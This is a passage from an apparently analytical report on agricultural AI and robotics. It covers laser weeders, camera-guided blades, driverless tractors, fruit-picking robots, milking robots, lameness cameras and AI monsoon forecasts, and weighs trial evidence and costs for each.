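Josh Roberts, who ran Triangle at the time, attributed the extra cost of romaine to thinning, the removal of surplus seedlings so that the rest have room to grow. The laser thinned and weeded in the same pass, and thinning is valuable in itself. Carbon Robotics' *Precision Lettuce Thinning* reports a trial in two lettuce fields, in which the University of California's extension service and a commercial grower compared the LaserWeeder with an automated spray thinner. Hand crews then removed "doubles", plants left too close together. They needed 102 minutes an acre after the laser and 177 after the spray thinner in one field, and 107 and 270 in the other. The laser also left 11 and 15 per cent more lettuces standing, which could be worth more than the labour saved if the extra plants reach a saleable size. However, the trial was small, and the LaserWeeder's maker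 chose to publish these results without any costs.

Both farms had to reorganise their work around the machine. Braga's director of farming, Kyle Harmon, told Western Growers that the best time to use it is 7 to 10 days after the weeds germinate. Before then, the ground may still be too soft for the machine and tractor, which together weigh more than 9 tonnes, and afterwards the weeds are too big to kill. Braga now staggers its sowing so that the laser can reach each field in time. The machine also shot some of the arugula at first, because the network did not recognise every variety at every stage of growth. Carbon Robotics took a day and a half to correct the problem.

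At Braga, the laser weeder covers 0.8 acres an hour, or about 14 acres in an 18-hour day. A See & Spray boom moving at 15 miles an hour covers 14 acres in about four minutes. Present speeds and prices rule lasers out for most row crops.

### What the independent trials found

Thierry Besançon of Rutgers University and Lynn Sosnoskie of Cornell have tested laser weeding in vegetables since 2024. According to Rutgers (2026), the weeds in their laser plots weighed over 97 per cent less than those in untreated plots. The laser controlled lambsquarters and ragweed as well as standard herbicides did, and sometimes better. Crop injury was about 1 per cent in peas and 2 to 3 per cent in spinach and beets. Spinach plants were often larger after laser weeding than after herbicide, because some herbicides stunted them.

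In the trials, the laser was less reliable against purslane and annual grasses, although both Californian farms had listed purslane among the weeds it killed. Harmon did notice a similar weakness with goosefoot, which has several growing points for the laser to hit.

The machine often worked best with a residual herbicide, which left fewer weeds to shoot and let it move faster. Growing Produce's *Auto Weeders Becoming Potent New Tools in Vegetable Fields* describes a University of California spinach trial in which plots that received both also had the fewest weeds and took the least time to weed by hand. Organic growers generally cannot use that combination, although they have some of the largest hand-weeding bills. In Rutgers' *Blast Them*, Besançon suggests that later versions might run at five miles an hour instead of one or two, which would help organic growers more.

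The University of Arizona's *Do Robotic Weeders Really Work in the Desert Southwest?* (2025) reports that various kinds of robotic weeder remove 30 to 98 per cent of weeds, depending on the machine and how weedy the field is. In trials at Yuma, hand crews averaged 2.8 hours an acre, and as little as 0.4 hours when a robot had gone first. At Braga's $24 an hour, a saving of 2.4 hours is worth about $58 an acre, which would not cover a laser's running costs. By comparison, Braga's crews had been spending 37.5 hours an acre. A grower deciding whether to buy a laser should therefore look at the hand-weeding bill before the percentage of weeds killed.

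### Camera-guided blades

A standard cultivator drags blades between the rows and leaves an unweeded strip 10 to 13 centimetres wide around the crop's seed line. Smart cultivators weed inside that strip by using cameras to find each plant and moving their knives around it. The University of California team tested two of them in lettuce. On commercial farms, the Stout Smart Cultivator removed 53 to 99 per cent of the weeds, and the hand crews that followed needed 4.6 to 8.6 hours an acre instead of 10.1 to 11.5. The FarmWise Titan removed 32 to 69 per cent, and hand weeding took 9.8 to 10.9 hours an acre instead of 11.2 to 23.4. Neither machine reduced yields.

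At the midpoint of each range, the Stout saves about four hours an acre, or roughly $100 at Braga's wage. Blades suit crops such as romaine that grow with gaps between the plants. Spinach and other baby leaves grow too close together for blades, so the main alternative to the laser for those crops is hand weeding.

FarmWise began winding down in March 2025 after raising $65 million. AgNavigator's *Agtech casualties serve up warning about operational costs* suggests that the company may have suffered because it offered weeding as a service instead of selling machines, which kept its operating costs high. Its results in the lettuce trials were respectable, so growers cannot judge from trial results alone whether a supplier will last.

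Laser weeders and camera-guided blades both rate "sold to some farms". Both have customers, and independent trials broadly agree, but there is little evidence of repeat purchases. The closest evidence is that Triangle, which bought a Stout cultivator in 2019, still preferred it in romaine after trying the laser.

### Deere's step-by-step route to driverless tractors

Tractors have long been able to follow a satellite-guided line while a driver sits in the cab and watches for trouble. A driverless tractor also has to do the watching, which requires deep learning. A neural network checks images from cameras around the machine for anything the field map leaves out, such as a person, an animal or a parked truck. If it misses a person, the tractor may kill them. Too many false alarms make the tractor stop repeatedly, and the farmer has to drive back to it each time.

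John Deere began with tillage, the loosening of soil between crops. The job is forgiving because there is no growing crop to damage and usually plenty of open space. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), Michael Porter, who markets Deere's large tractors, says the farmer drives into a field that the system has already mapped, chooses how to till it, adjusts the tool and leaves. The farmer can then watch live camera feeds on a phone and change the speed or depth while driving another machine elsewhere, according to Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage*.

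The tractor also has to track the exact position of the tool behind it. AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying* describes a ripper (a heavy tool that breaks up compacted soil) that has its own lights, cameras and satellite receiver.

Deere sells the system as an upgrade. The company says it spent five years working with test customers before offering the kit, which fits certain large tractors from the 2020 and 2022 model years onwards (John Deere, 2025). For 2026, it made more tillage tools ready for driverless work and announced a kit for rippers built since 2016 (John Deere, 2026). By October, it had added hands-free baling of maize stalks and straw (AgriNews, *John Deere adds features to improve efficiencies for customers*, 2026). Farmers can therefore try one job at a time on machines they already own.

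The saving in wages is modest. A driver at $25 an hour costs $300 for a 12-hour day, so a farm that tills for 20 days a year would save at most $6,000, before paying for the kit. The stronger case for driverless tillage is that it frees drivers for harvest, which often overlaps with tillage and can leave a farm short of drivers. Porter told AgWeb that farmers could haul grain all day and return to find 60 to 80 per cent of their fields already ripped. That is a salesman's estimate, not a trial result, and the benefit would be greatest on a farm that cannot find a second driver at any wage.

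Driverless tillage is therefore also rated "sold to some farms". A higher rating would require independent trials that measure how often the tractor stops unnecessarily and how much of the day the farmer spends attending to it.

### What went wrong at Monarch

Monarch Tractor, founded in California in 2018, built a battery-powered tractor that was narrow enough for vineyard rows and was supposed to drive itself using cameras. It cost about $100,000. *Monarch Tractor's Rise and Reset* (Shipp) puts the company's funding at more than $240 million and its valuation at over $500 million. In July 2024 Monarch announced a $133 million funding round, which the trade publication Precision Farming Dealer calls the largest ever in farm robotics. It laid off 15 per cent of its staff the same month.

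The driving did not work well enough. Miami Herald's *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California's wine industry* quotes Patrick O'Connor, an organic grower and early customer, whose tractors too often veered off line and damaged his vines. A drift of 30 centimetres does more harm in a vineyard, where it can injure a plant that took years to establish, than on bare ground, where the farmer can till the strip again.

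In November 2025 Burks Tractor, a dealership in Idaho, sued Monarch over ten tractors it had bought for more than $770,000. Burks alleges that Monarch sold them as fully autonomous, tried and failed to make them drive themselves, admitted that they had limitations and then refused to take them back. Monarch's own announcements partly support the complaint. In 2025, a year after Burks began buying, the company introduced what it called the first commercially available fully autonomous feature in a driver-optional tractor. The feature pushed feed along outdoor lanes at dairies, a much simpler job than working between vines.

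The battery was a second weakness. Walter Duflock, a rancher and vice president of Western Growers, told the Miami Herald that many Californian farms have little or no charging equipment and cannot wait for a tractor to charge in a busy season. Monarch also depended on the electronics manufacturer Foxconn to build its tractors, and in August 2025 Foxconn sold the factory. Monarch laid off nearly all its staff that autumn. In April 2026 it sold its technology to the construction-machinery maker Caterpillar. Bloomberg first reported the deal, according to Thorpe's *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor*.

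If Deere's driverless kit fails, the tractor is still an ordinary diesel that any employee can drive. When Monarch's software failed, its customers had tractors that needed a driver and long stops for charging, and one of them, O'Connor, now uses his as a battery and to cut wood.

### Why picking fruit is harder

A picking robot has to recognise a fruit, work out its position in three dimensions, reach it without hitting a branch, detach it and set it down unbruised. Because errors accumulate, a robot that succeeds at each of these five steps 95 per cent of the time picks only about 77 per cent of the fruit it tries for.

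Hidden fruit causes many of the failures. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with a robot that Michigan State University and the US Department of Agriculture developed. A neural network outlines each apple in a picture, a depth camera measures how far away it is, and an arm grips it with a silicone suction cup and twists it off. When leaves cover most of an apple, the camera may collect too few depth readings for the robot to recognise it, or capture only one edge, so that the robot misjudges the centre. In laboratory tests the cup sealed if it landed within 1.5 centimetres of the centre, so a larger error can mean a miss. Leaves that a human picker would lift aside also break the seal if they get between the cup and the apple, and a branch that the arm pushes aside can move the apple.

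Soft fruit is also easy to damage. A grip firm enough to pull a ripe berry from its stem can crush it, and moving faster makes damage more likely. Some designers avoid touching the fruit. The Packer's *Precision Over Pressure* describes a tomato robot from Eternal.ag that grips and cuts only the stalk, then puts the whole bunch in a basket. This works when the stalk is visible, but in strawberry fields it is often hidden.

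Blueberries combine both problems, because ripe and unripe berries grow in the same cluster. *CLASP* (2026) tested a soft rolling gripper on a research farm in Georgia. The gripper picked 32 berries a minute, 90 per cent of them ripe, compared with 55 a minute and 98 per cent for a person. The full robot succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, too few to show much about how it would perform over a season.

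### Apples

Zhu and colleagues tried their two-armed robot in two commercial orchards in Washington State in October 2025. It succeeded in 80 per cent of 1,738 attempts, and each arm took 7.5 seconds per attempt. These figures leave out stops where the team was still adjusting the machine. At that pace and success rate, the two arms together pick one apple every 4.7 seconds, not counting the time to move between trees. A human picker takes about 2.6 seconds per apple, based on a standard planning figure of an hour and a half to fill a bin of about 2,100 apples.

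The 80 per cent also excludes apples that the robot never attempts because it cannot see or reach them, so the robot harvests a smaller share of the crop. Renfu Lu, who leads the project at the Department of Agriculture, said in FreshFruitPortal's *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate* that the robot picked 60 to 80 per cent in Michigan orchards, where the trees are less uniform. A hand crew has to pick the rest. The robot cannot yet choose apples by ripeness, which many varieties require.

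The damage results depended on when the team checked the apples. Right after picking, 91.2 per cent of the robot's apples in Michigan met the top grade, and only 0.7 per cent fell below the top two. Varieties differed: 98 per cent of EverCrisp apples met the top grade, compared with 85 per cent of Pink Lady. Results were worse for a third variety, Nicoter, after a month in cold storage. About 34 per cent of the robot's apples had lost their stems, and 12 to 19 per cent had punctured skin, compared with 6.5 per cent of apples picked by hand. Bruising was low throughout, at no more than 5 per cent. Each group had fewer than 200 apples, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

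Fruit damage has a large effect on what a robot is worth. In *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands*, Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues (2025) built a partial budget for Gala apples in Washington. They assumed that a nine-armed robot takes 5 seconds per apple per arm and picks 60 per cent of the fruit, with workers picking the rest. They also assumed that 75 per cent of the robot's apples could be sold fresh, compared with 80 per cent of those picked by hand. The robot cuts picking labour costs by $1,148 an acre, but lower-quality fruit reduces revenue by $999. Once packing, fuel, repairs and overheads are included, $248 an acre is left each year to pay for the robot. Over ten years and 40.5 acres, that would justify a price of about $79,000.

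| Change from the base case | Robot price at which the grower breaks even |
|---|---|
| Base case | $79,000 |
| Wages 25% higher | $180,000 |
| 3 seconds per apple instead of 5 | $155,000 |
| Robot damages 1% more fruit than hand picking, not 5% | $224,000 |
| Robot damages 7.5% more | Below zero |
| One operator for each robot, not one for two | $7,000 |

Reducing damage from 5 points to 1 is worth nearly twice as much as cutting the picking time from 5 seconds to 3. If packers reject punctured apples, the storage results put the robot's extra damage between about 5 and 13 points. At that level, a grower could justify paying at most $79,000 for the robot, and possibly nothing. Grading done straight after picking would suggest a far higher price. The machine in the budget is also nearly seven times as fast as the real one, because it has nine arms and each is quicker. Washington State University's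 *2025 Robotic Apple Harvesters* adds that Honeycrisp, which bruises more easily, is a weaker prospect with current technology.

Apple pickers are "in field trials", and commercial attempts have stalled. Courtney reported in the trade magazine Good Fruit Grower that only one company's robot was picking apples in Washington in 2024. That company, Advanced.farm, was running two machines on trial with eight orchard companies and hoped for commercial adoption by 2027. It closed the following spring, short of the $5 million to $10 million that its founder thought it needed, according to Good Fruit Grower's *Citing funding shortfall, advanced.farm shuts down work on apple harvester*. The machinery maker CNH later bought its technology, as FreshPlaza's *Robotic apple picking tech acquired to boost automation efforts* reports. The Israeli company Tevel has used flying robots to pick apples for the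 fruit company Unifrutti in Chile, according to Fruitnet. Michigan State has formed a start-up to sell the two-armed robot, but delivery is still some years off.

### Strawberries

Adham Ghazali, co-founder of the robot maker DailyRobotics, estimates that picking an acre of Californian strawberries can cost $43,000 a year. Many start-ups are working on strawberry pickers because there is so much labour to replace, but AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race* found that most were still in trials.

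Ghazali says DailyRobotics' robot picks two to three times as fast as a person and bruises about 4 per cent of the fruit. It picks about 30 kilograms an hour in the field. Ingenia's *Fruit-picking robots* gives 15 to 30 kilograms an hour for human pickers in Britain, so the robot seems closer to matching a fast picker. The company's stronger claim is that one operator can manage eight robots. That would mean 240 kilograms per hour of labour, which would greatly reduce the labour needed even if each robot only matched human speed. DailyRobotics planned to place its first robots with a Californian customer in April 2026.

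A slow robot can partly make up for its speed by working longer hours. *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) argues that a robot taking 6 seconds per berry over a 20-hour shift matches a person who takes 1.2 seconds. That holds only if the person stops after four hours, so that each picks 12,000 berries in a shift. Someone who works four more hours at half speed picks 18,000, and to match that, the robot would need to pick a berry every 4 seconds. The same paper puts the average success rate of existing robots at about 66 per cent, and lower where the plants are dense.

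A fan can help a robot pick strawberries by blowing dense leaves aside. ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan* describes a prototype that picked 58.1 per cent of berries outdoors without a fan and 73.9 per cent with one. Its arm is still too expensive and delicate for farm use.

Growers can also raise the plants on tabletop systems, where the berries hang over the edge of a waist-high trough, clear of most of the leaves. Ingenia reported some years ago that the British company Dogtooth had 70 robots picking tabletop strawberries commercially, but had not yet matched the cost of human picking, about 50 pence a kilogram. In the Los Angeles Times article *California’s strawberry fields may not be forever. Could robots help?* (2022), Tortuga, an American rival, said that its robots were on their way to picking nearly as many berries as people, with 95 per cent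 accuracy, and its paying customer agreed. Tortuga charged a flat price per box, so the grower took little of the risk. It has since sold its robots and technology to Oishii, which grows strawberries indoors. Fruitnet's *Acquisition sees company’s vertical berry farm take another big step* calls the robots the world's largest commercial harvesting fleet.

Tabletop and indoor strawberry pickers are "sold to some farms". Pickers for berries grown in the ground are mostly "in field trials".

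### Greenhouse tomatoes

Greenhouses suit picking robots better than orchards. The rows are straight and there is no rain. The harvest also lasts for months, so a grower can spread the machine's cost over far more working days than the 90 in the apple budget.

The plants are still dense, so the network has to recognise stems and other obstacles as well as red tomatoes. Brandon Contino, who runs the American company Four Growers, told AgFunderNews' *Meet the founder* that breaking a stem early in the season loses the grower 30 weeks of yield from that plant. Contino says a human picker takes about one second per tomato. Beckhoff (2026), which supplies the robot's control system, reports a best time of 2.79 seconds for the robot in testing. Four Growers also had to build a cart that handles full crates, because a robot that stops whenever a crate is full still needs someone beside it.

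Several Four Growers robots now pick snack tomatoes by suction at Westburg, a Dutch grower. Westburg told HortiDaily that one was ready to start a week after installation (*First fleet of tomato-harvesting robots operating in Dutch greenhouse*). Other suppliers are at an earlier stage. Certhon and Denso have piloted their Artemy robot in an eight-hectare greenhouse, according to Certhon's *Harvest robot Artemy proves its value at The Valley Growers*. HortiDaily's *Limited trial slots still available for harvest robot for snack tomatoes* reports that the Japanese company inaho raised the share of the crop its robot picks from about 15 to more than 45 per cent, at 20 kilograms an hour. About four of its robots cover a hectare.

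Workers still have to walk every row to pick the tomatoes a robot leaves behind, so a robot that picks 45 per cent of them saves less than 45 per cent of the labour. Inaho gives a more useful measure in HortiDaily's *First Belgian grower starts working with snack tomato harvest robot*, where it reports that its robot lets workers handle two more rows a day. The company calls the robot commercially ready but was still recruiting growers for trials in 2026, so it rates as "in field trials". Four Growers' robot rates as "sold to some farms" for snack tomatoes.

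## What have milking robots and animal monitoring done for dairy farms?

Milking robots are the only harvesting robots that farms already buy in large numbers. They reduce the time family-run dairies spend milking, and American farms with them seem to earn more from their milk, although the main estimate of the gain is uncertain. Most of these robots probably work without deep learning. Newer camera systems use deep learning to detect lameness from how cows walk, and in tests on working farms they found about half of the lame cows.

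### How a box robot milks a cow

The common type of milking robot is the box robot, a stall that milks one cow at a time. *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026), a US Department of Agriculture study, describes the usual sequence. The cow walks up when she chooses, drawn by feed. A sensor on her collar identifies her, and the gate opens only if she is due for milking. The robot washes her teats, which also prompts her to release milk. A detection system then locates the teats in three dimensions, and an arm attaches four cups one by one. While the milk flows, sensors measure its quantity, temperature, electrical conductivity and cell count, which rises when the udder is infected. The cups come off, the robot disinfects the teats with iodine, and the cow leaves.

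Finding the teats is the hardest step, because udders differ in shape and cows move. Older robots used lasers or ultrasound, and the farmer had to teach them each cow's teat positions. According to GlobalSpec's *3D sensor supports fully automated milking system* (2020), a newer robot from the Swedish company DeLaval doesn't need this teaching. It has a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by timing reflected light, and the supplier says it attaches the cups 99 per cent of the time. Ag Proud's *DeLaval VMS V300* credits "proprietary algorithms", which may or may not include a neural network.

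BouMatic, a rival maker, says its Gemini Up robot combines the same kind of camera with machine learning and adapts to each cow's udder. This combination is recent. *Teat Pose Estimation via RGBD Segmentation for Automated Milking* (2021) cites a 2019 review that found three-dimensional deep learning not yet usable in milking because training data was lacking. The robots counted in American surveys in 2016 and 2021 were therefore mostly older designs, so their results are weak evidence about deep learning.

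Robots are also poor at spotting clinical mastitis, an udder infection that often produces clots in the milk, which a person can see when drawing the first milk by hand. *In line detection of clinical mastitis by identifying clots in milk* (2024) describes a neural network that looks for clots in photographs of the milk filter. The team made its 696 pictures by adding clots and debris to milk, so this tool is "research only".

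### Why mid-sized dairies buy them

Box milking robots first appeared in the Netherlands in 1992. By 2017 farms worldwide had more than 35,000, the great majority in Europe. In the United States, farms with robots produced 4 per cent of the milk in 2016 and 6 per cent in 2021. The most common herd size among American farms with robots was 50 to 149 cows, but dairies of that size are numerous. The share of farms with a robot was highest, at 13 per cent, among those with 150 to 499 cows, and only 3 per cent among those with 500 or more. These shares are imprecise because the survey included few farms with robots.

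Most farm machinery favours large farms, but a box robot milks only 50 to 70 cows, so a bigger herd needs more robots. McFadden and Raff put the price at $150,000 to $200,000 and maintenance at $20,000 to $25,000 a year. A robot costs about $44,000 a year at the midpoints of those ranges, assuming a ten-year life, no resale value and 5 per cent interest on the average value. That is $740 a cow for a herd of 60 and $1,110 for a herd of 40. A herd of 600 needs ten robots, so the cost per cow is also $740.

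The benefits shrink as herds grow. The table compares farms with and without robots in the 2016 and 2021 surveys. Costs are per hundredweight of milk (100 pounds, or 45 kilograms).

| Herd size | Labour cost without robots | Labour cost with robots | Milk per cow per year without robots | Milk per cow per year with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–149 cows | $10.23 | $6.62 | 182 | 214 |
| 150–499 cows | $4.63 | $2.88 | 212 | 231 |
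| 500 or more | $2.95 | $3.22 | 237 | 218 |

*Labour cost adds paid labour to unpaid family labour. Milk is in hundredweight. Calculated from McFadden and Raff's averages.*

On farms of 50 to 149 cows, the labour saving of $3.61 per hundredweight of milk slightly exceeds the robot's cost of about $3.46. However, the whole saving is unpaid family time, which the Department of Agriculture values at the wage a farmer could earn elsewhere, so a cash analysis would leave it out. Some of the saving reflects herd size, because the robot users in this group averaged 117 cows and the other farms averaged 82.

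Farms of 150 to 499 cows save less in total, $1.75, but 93 cents of it is wages. That cash saving may be why robots are most common on farms this size. But operators with robots on these farms spent more of their own time per hundredweight than those without, perhaps because they had fewer employees for the other jobs.

On the largest farms, hired crews milk many cows at once in parlours, and all labour costs only $2.95 per hundredweight of milk. At those farms' milk yields, a box robot would cost about $3.12 per hundredweight. The farms would also have to convert their parlours, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies*. Robotic carousels, rotating platforms that milk many cows at a time, suit large herds better and cost less per cow, but McFadden and Raff estimate that fewer than ten American dairies had one in 2024.

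The extra milk from robots matters as much as the labour they save. Cows that can visit a robot at any hour tend to be milked more often, which raises yield. Among farms of 50 to 149 cows, 71 per cent of robot users averaged at least three milkings a day, against 2 per cent of the rest. Robot users' cows each gave 32 hundredweight more milk a year, worth about $760 at the average milk price. If the robots caused the whole difference, the extra milk would cover their cost, before counting extra feed. Most farms with 500 or more cows already milk three times a day with hired crews, so they have less to gain.

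### Does a robot raise profit?

McFadden and Raff tried to estimate how much of the difference the technology itself causes. They pooled 6,830 farm records from Department of Agriculture surveys in 2000, 2005, 2010, 2016 and 2021. Only the last two surveys covered robots, so the analysis of robots uses 2,253 records. The outcome is net returns per hundredweight, which are revenue from milk, cattle and other dairy income minus operating costs and overheads, including unpaid labour.

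In the study's full calculation, box robots raised net returns by $3.15 per hundredweight of milk, and using two or more of three classes of precision technology raised them by $3.18. Each gain equals 13 per cent of the average milk price of $23.65. The study's summary wrongly describes both as a "13 percent" rise in net returns, which were negative for most groups of farms. The result for technology classes has little to do with deep learning, because the classes are milking equipment, breeding technologies and data systems, and a farm could qualify by using artificial insemination and keeping records on each cow.

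Farms that bought robots already differed from other farms, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. The buyers averaged 501 cows, compared with 258 on other farms, and had an average net worth of $5.7 million, compared with $3.4 million. They also had newer barns. In a regression that adjusts for such differences, as well as for state and year, the estimated gain from robots is only $1.00 per hundredweight. If robots made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

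The regression cannot allow for things the survey did not record, such as skill or enthusiasm for technology. McFadden and Raff therefore used two linked equations:

*adoption = effect of recorded traits + u*

*net returns = gain from adoption + effect of recorded traits + e*

Here *u* and *e* stand for the unrecorded factors that affect adoption and net returns. If the two are related, the simple regression mixes the robot's effect with the effects of these factors. The model estimated a correlation of −0.27 between them, meaning that farms unusually likely to buy a robot also tended to earn less than their recorded traits would suggest. Perhaps some bought robots because they could not find workers. Adjusting for this correlation raises the estimated gain from $1.00 to $3.15.

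The correction is fragile. The evidence that *u* and *e* are related is borderline (*p* = 0.053), and if they are not, the $1.00 estimate is the better one. The correction would be more convincing if the model included a variable that affects whether a farm buys a robot but has no other effect on its profits, such as the distance to a robot dealer. Instead, the model predicts adoption from net worth, parlour use and the costs of labour and feed, all of which affect profit directly. Robots also change labour costs, so the model partly uses a result of buying a robot to predict who bought one. Each survey covers only farms still in business, so it misses any that bought robots and failed.

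The model also holds operating and overhead costs per hundredweight roughly constant. Those costs include labour and the yearly cost of the machine, so the $3.15 leaves out both the robot's main saving and its price. McFadden and Raff attribute the gain to higher revenue and productivity. But producing more milk does not raise revenue per hundredweight, and there is no obvious way a robot could raise that revenue by 13 per cent. The $3.15 is therefore not a suitable figure for the return on a robot in a farmer's partial budget.

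Earlier work, which McFadden and Raff review, was less favourable. Bijl and colleagues compared 62 Dutch farms in 2007 and found similar margins with and without robots, though robot farms earned more per full-time worker. Steeneveld and colleagues found no difference in net output among 400 Dutch farms in 2012. A 2017 simulation by Salfer and colleagues favoured robots over parlours on American farms of 120 and 240 cows, provided milking labour fell to 45 minutes per robot, yields rose slightly, the robots lasted ten years and the farm needed no new building.

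Box milking robots count as "sold and used at scale" because they have been on sale for three decades and number in the tens of thousands. Whether buying one is profitable depends mostly on the value of the family's time and whether the old parlour needs replacing anyway. If it does, the farm can subtract the price of a new parlour from the cost of the robot.

### Cameras that look for lame cows

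Lameness affects roughly 20 to 30 per cent of cows in commercial dairy herds, according to the review *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals*. It is painful and reduces milk yield and fertility. Most cases come from hoof damage, which a trimmer can treat. But farm staff often miss the early signs, such as an arched back, a bobbing head or a shortened stride.

CattleEye, a system developed in Belfast and sold by the dairy equipment maker GEA, uses deep learning to look for those signs. A camera films each cow as she leaves the milking parlour, and the software scores her movement from 0 (normal) to 100 (severely lame). According to AgriNews' *GEA sees new potential in dairy breeding* (2026), it also estimates body condition, a measure of her fat reserves. The trials below tested only the lameness score.

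Such a camera is hard to test against human scores. UBC Dairy Centre's *Reimagining Lameness Assessments on Farm with Elo-rankings, crowd workers, and AI* (2025) explains that trained assessors often disagree about the same cow, and that one assessor may score the same video differently on another day. Inconsistent scores weaken the training data as well as the test. Inspecting the hooves gives a more reliable answer.

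*Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system* (Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) compared CattleEye's camera-based lameness scores with human scores and hoof examinations on 11 British farms. Four vets scored cows in 42 sessions, which gave 40,116 pairs of human and CattleEye scores. The vets and the camera agreed on whether a cow was lame more than 80 per cent of the time, but agreement was only "fair" after allowing for chance. Another vet then examined the feet of 2,515 cows. The camera had flagged 53 per cent of those with severe hoof damage, while human scorers, who checked a smaller group, had flagged 60 per cent. Both also flagged more than a fifth of the cows without such damage. The camera's advantage is that it monitors cows every day. Scores for cows with severe damage had begun to rise 23 days before the hoof trimming that revealed it.

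An American test gave similar results. In *Dairy cattle lameness scoring systems, measures of agreement and diagnostic test evaluation*, Poudel, Shepley and Cramer (2026) compared two unnamed commercial camera systems with a trained scorer between April 2025 and January 2026. The systems found 47 and 51 per cent of the lame cows and correctly identified about 79 per cent of the sound ones. In a herd of 1,000 with 270 lame cows, the better system would find about 137 of them and miss 133. It would also flag about 151 sound cows, so fewer than half of the cows it flagged would be lame.

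The two systems found only 34 and 38 per cent of the severely lame cows. Poudel and colleagues describe the agreement between the systems and the scorer on severe lameness as near-perfect, but fewer than 3 per cent of the cows were severely lame, so a camera that never flagged one would agree with the scorer about 97 per cent of the time.

A list of cows flagged as lame can help even if half the cows on it are not lame, because hoof trimmers have time for only a few extra cows a week and would do worse picking at random. Farmers Weekly's *How a low-cost camera improves lameness detection for dairy farm* describes a system that lets farmers set the cut-off, so a farm with a busy trimmer can list only the cows with the highest scores. However, staff may stop checking cows themselves. In AHDB's *Position statement on the use of automated detection methods for lameness*, a British industry group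 recommends continuing visual checks alongside the cameras and validating each system on farms that did not supply its training data.

### Do the cows end up healthier?

Finding lame cows is useful only if treatment follows and works. In *An evaluation of early intervention protocols*, Cramer, Shepley and colleagues (2022) tested early trimming in a herd of 2,300. Each week, they picked cows whose CattleEye scores were rising, sent the odd-numbered cows for early trimming and left the even-numbered ones as a comparison. Over the next 56 days, the 64 cows in the trimming group spent 11 per cent of days above their previous worst score, compared with 13 per cent for the 68 others. The difference looked larger among first-time milkers and cows with low starting scores, but its uncertainty range reached zero in both groups. Three of the five authors worked for CattleEye, and the same camera system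 was used to select the cows and measure the outcome.

A later University of Liverpool trial on one large British farm was much more favourable. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports that cows monitored by CattleEye had a quarter as much severe lameness as the others, but it doesn't give the number of cows. The fourfold difference is also surprising because the camera detects severe hoof damage slightly less often than people do. Daily monitoring and prompt trimming could explain the difference, but so could better hoof care on the monitored side of the farm.

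Lameness cameras are therefore "sold to some farms". They have paying customers, and tests from two countries broadly agree on their accuracy. They lack evidence of repeat purchases and a trial of treatment on several farms in which the hoof inspectors do not know which cows the camera monitored.

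## Do AI weather forecasts change what farmers plant and earn?

A weather forecast can reach farms that will never own a camera sprayer or a milking robot, because a text message costs less than a cent to send. In 2025 India's government texted 38 million farmers a monsoon arrival forecast made partly with deep learning. Randomised trials show that farmers change what they plant when they get an accurate forecast, but there is less evidence that they earn more. The trial that the World Bank cites in favour of AI forecasting also used a forecast made without AI.

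### How an AI model forecasts the weather

A conventional forecast uses measurements of the atmosphere and the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move over the next few minutes. A two-week forecast repeats this calculation thousands of times. This takes a supercomputer, and the infrastructure can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025).

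An AI weather model replaces most or all of the physics equations in a conventional model with a neural network. Most developers train theirs on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state about six hours later. To forecast two weeks ahead, it makes 56 predictions in a row, each starting from the previous one.

Training an AI weather model is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. Some finished models run on a desktop computer. AIFS, the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based forecast, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. Anyone can download several of these models, so a weather service without a supercomputer can now make its own forecasts.

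AI models are also easier to test because they need little computing power to run. The monsoon arrives once a year, so six recent seasons give only six tests, but researchers can run an AI model on the weather of past decades and compare its forecasts with rain gauge records. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026), a team led from the University of Chicago did this for monsoons as far back as 1965.

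### Forecasting when the rains will last

Farmers who sow after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. The researchers therefore defined the monsoon's arrival, or onset, as the first five-day wet spell of normal strength for the area that is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next month. India's weather service forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor guide to when lasting rain will reach the rest of the country.

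Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model with a baseline, the average date of monsoon onset in each area. Across central India, most models' forecasts for the next 15 days were about two days closer to the true date than the baseline. For 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the baseline. The models also overestimated the probability of onset. The physics-based model did about as well as the best AI models, so the main advantage of AI here was cost rather than accuracy.

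The team chose two models, AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, partly for practical reasons such as how quickly it could run them on live data. NeuralGCM uses physics equations for large movements of air and neural networks for smaller processes.

Average onset dates are too easy a baseline for judging monsoon forecasts. A farmer who has seen no lasting rain by late June knows it is still to come, but the average date may already have passed. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tougher baseline that updates during the season. In one area where the rains had not arrived by 26 June, the fixed historical dates gave a 9 per cent chance of onset in the next week, while the updated baseline gave 42 per cent.

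The final forecast combines this updated baseline, drawn from 124 years of rain-gauge records, with the two AI models. For each of the next four weeks, a statistical model mainly uses the historical chance of onset and the wettest five days and driest ten days that each AI model predicts. Its weights are based on past seasons and differ by week, so the AI forecasts count most in the weeks when they have been most reliable. A predicted wet spell also counts for more at a time of year when rain usually lasts. The output is a probability of onset in each week, adjusted to correct the overconfidence.

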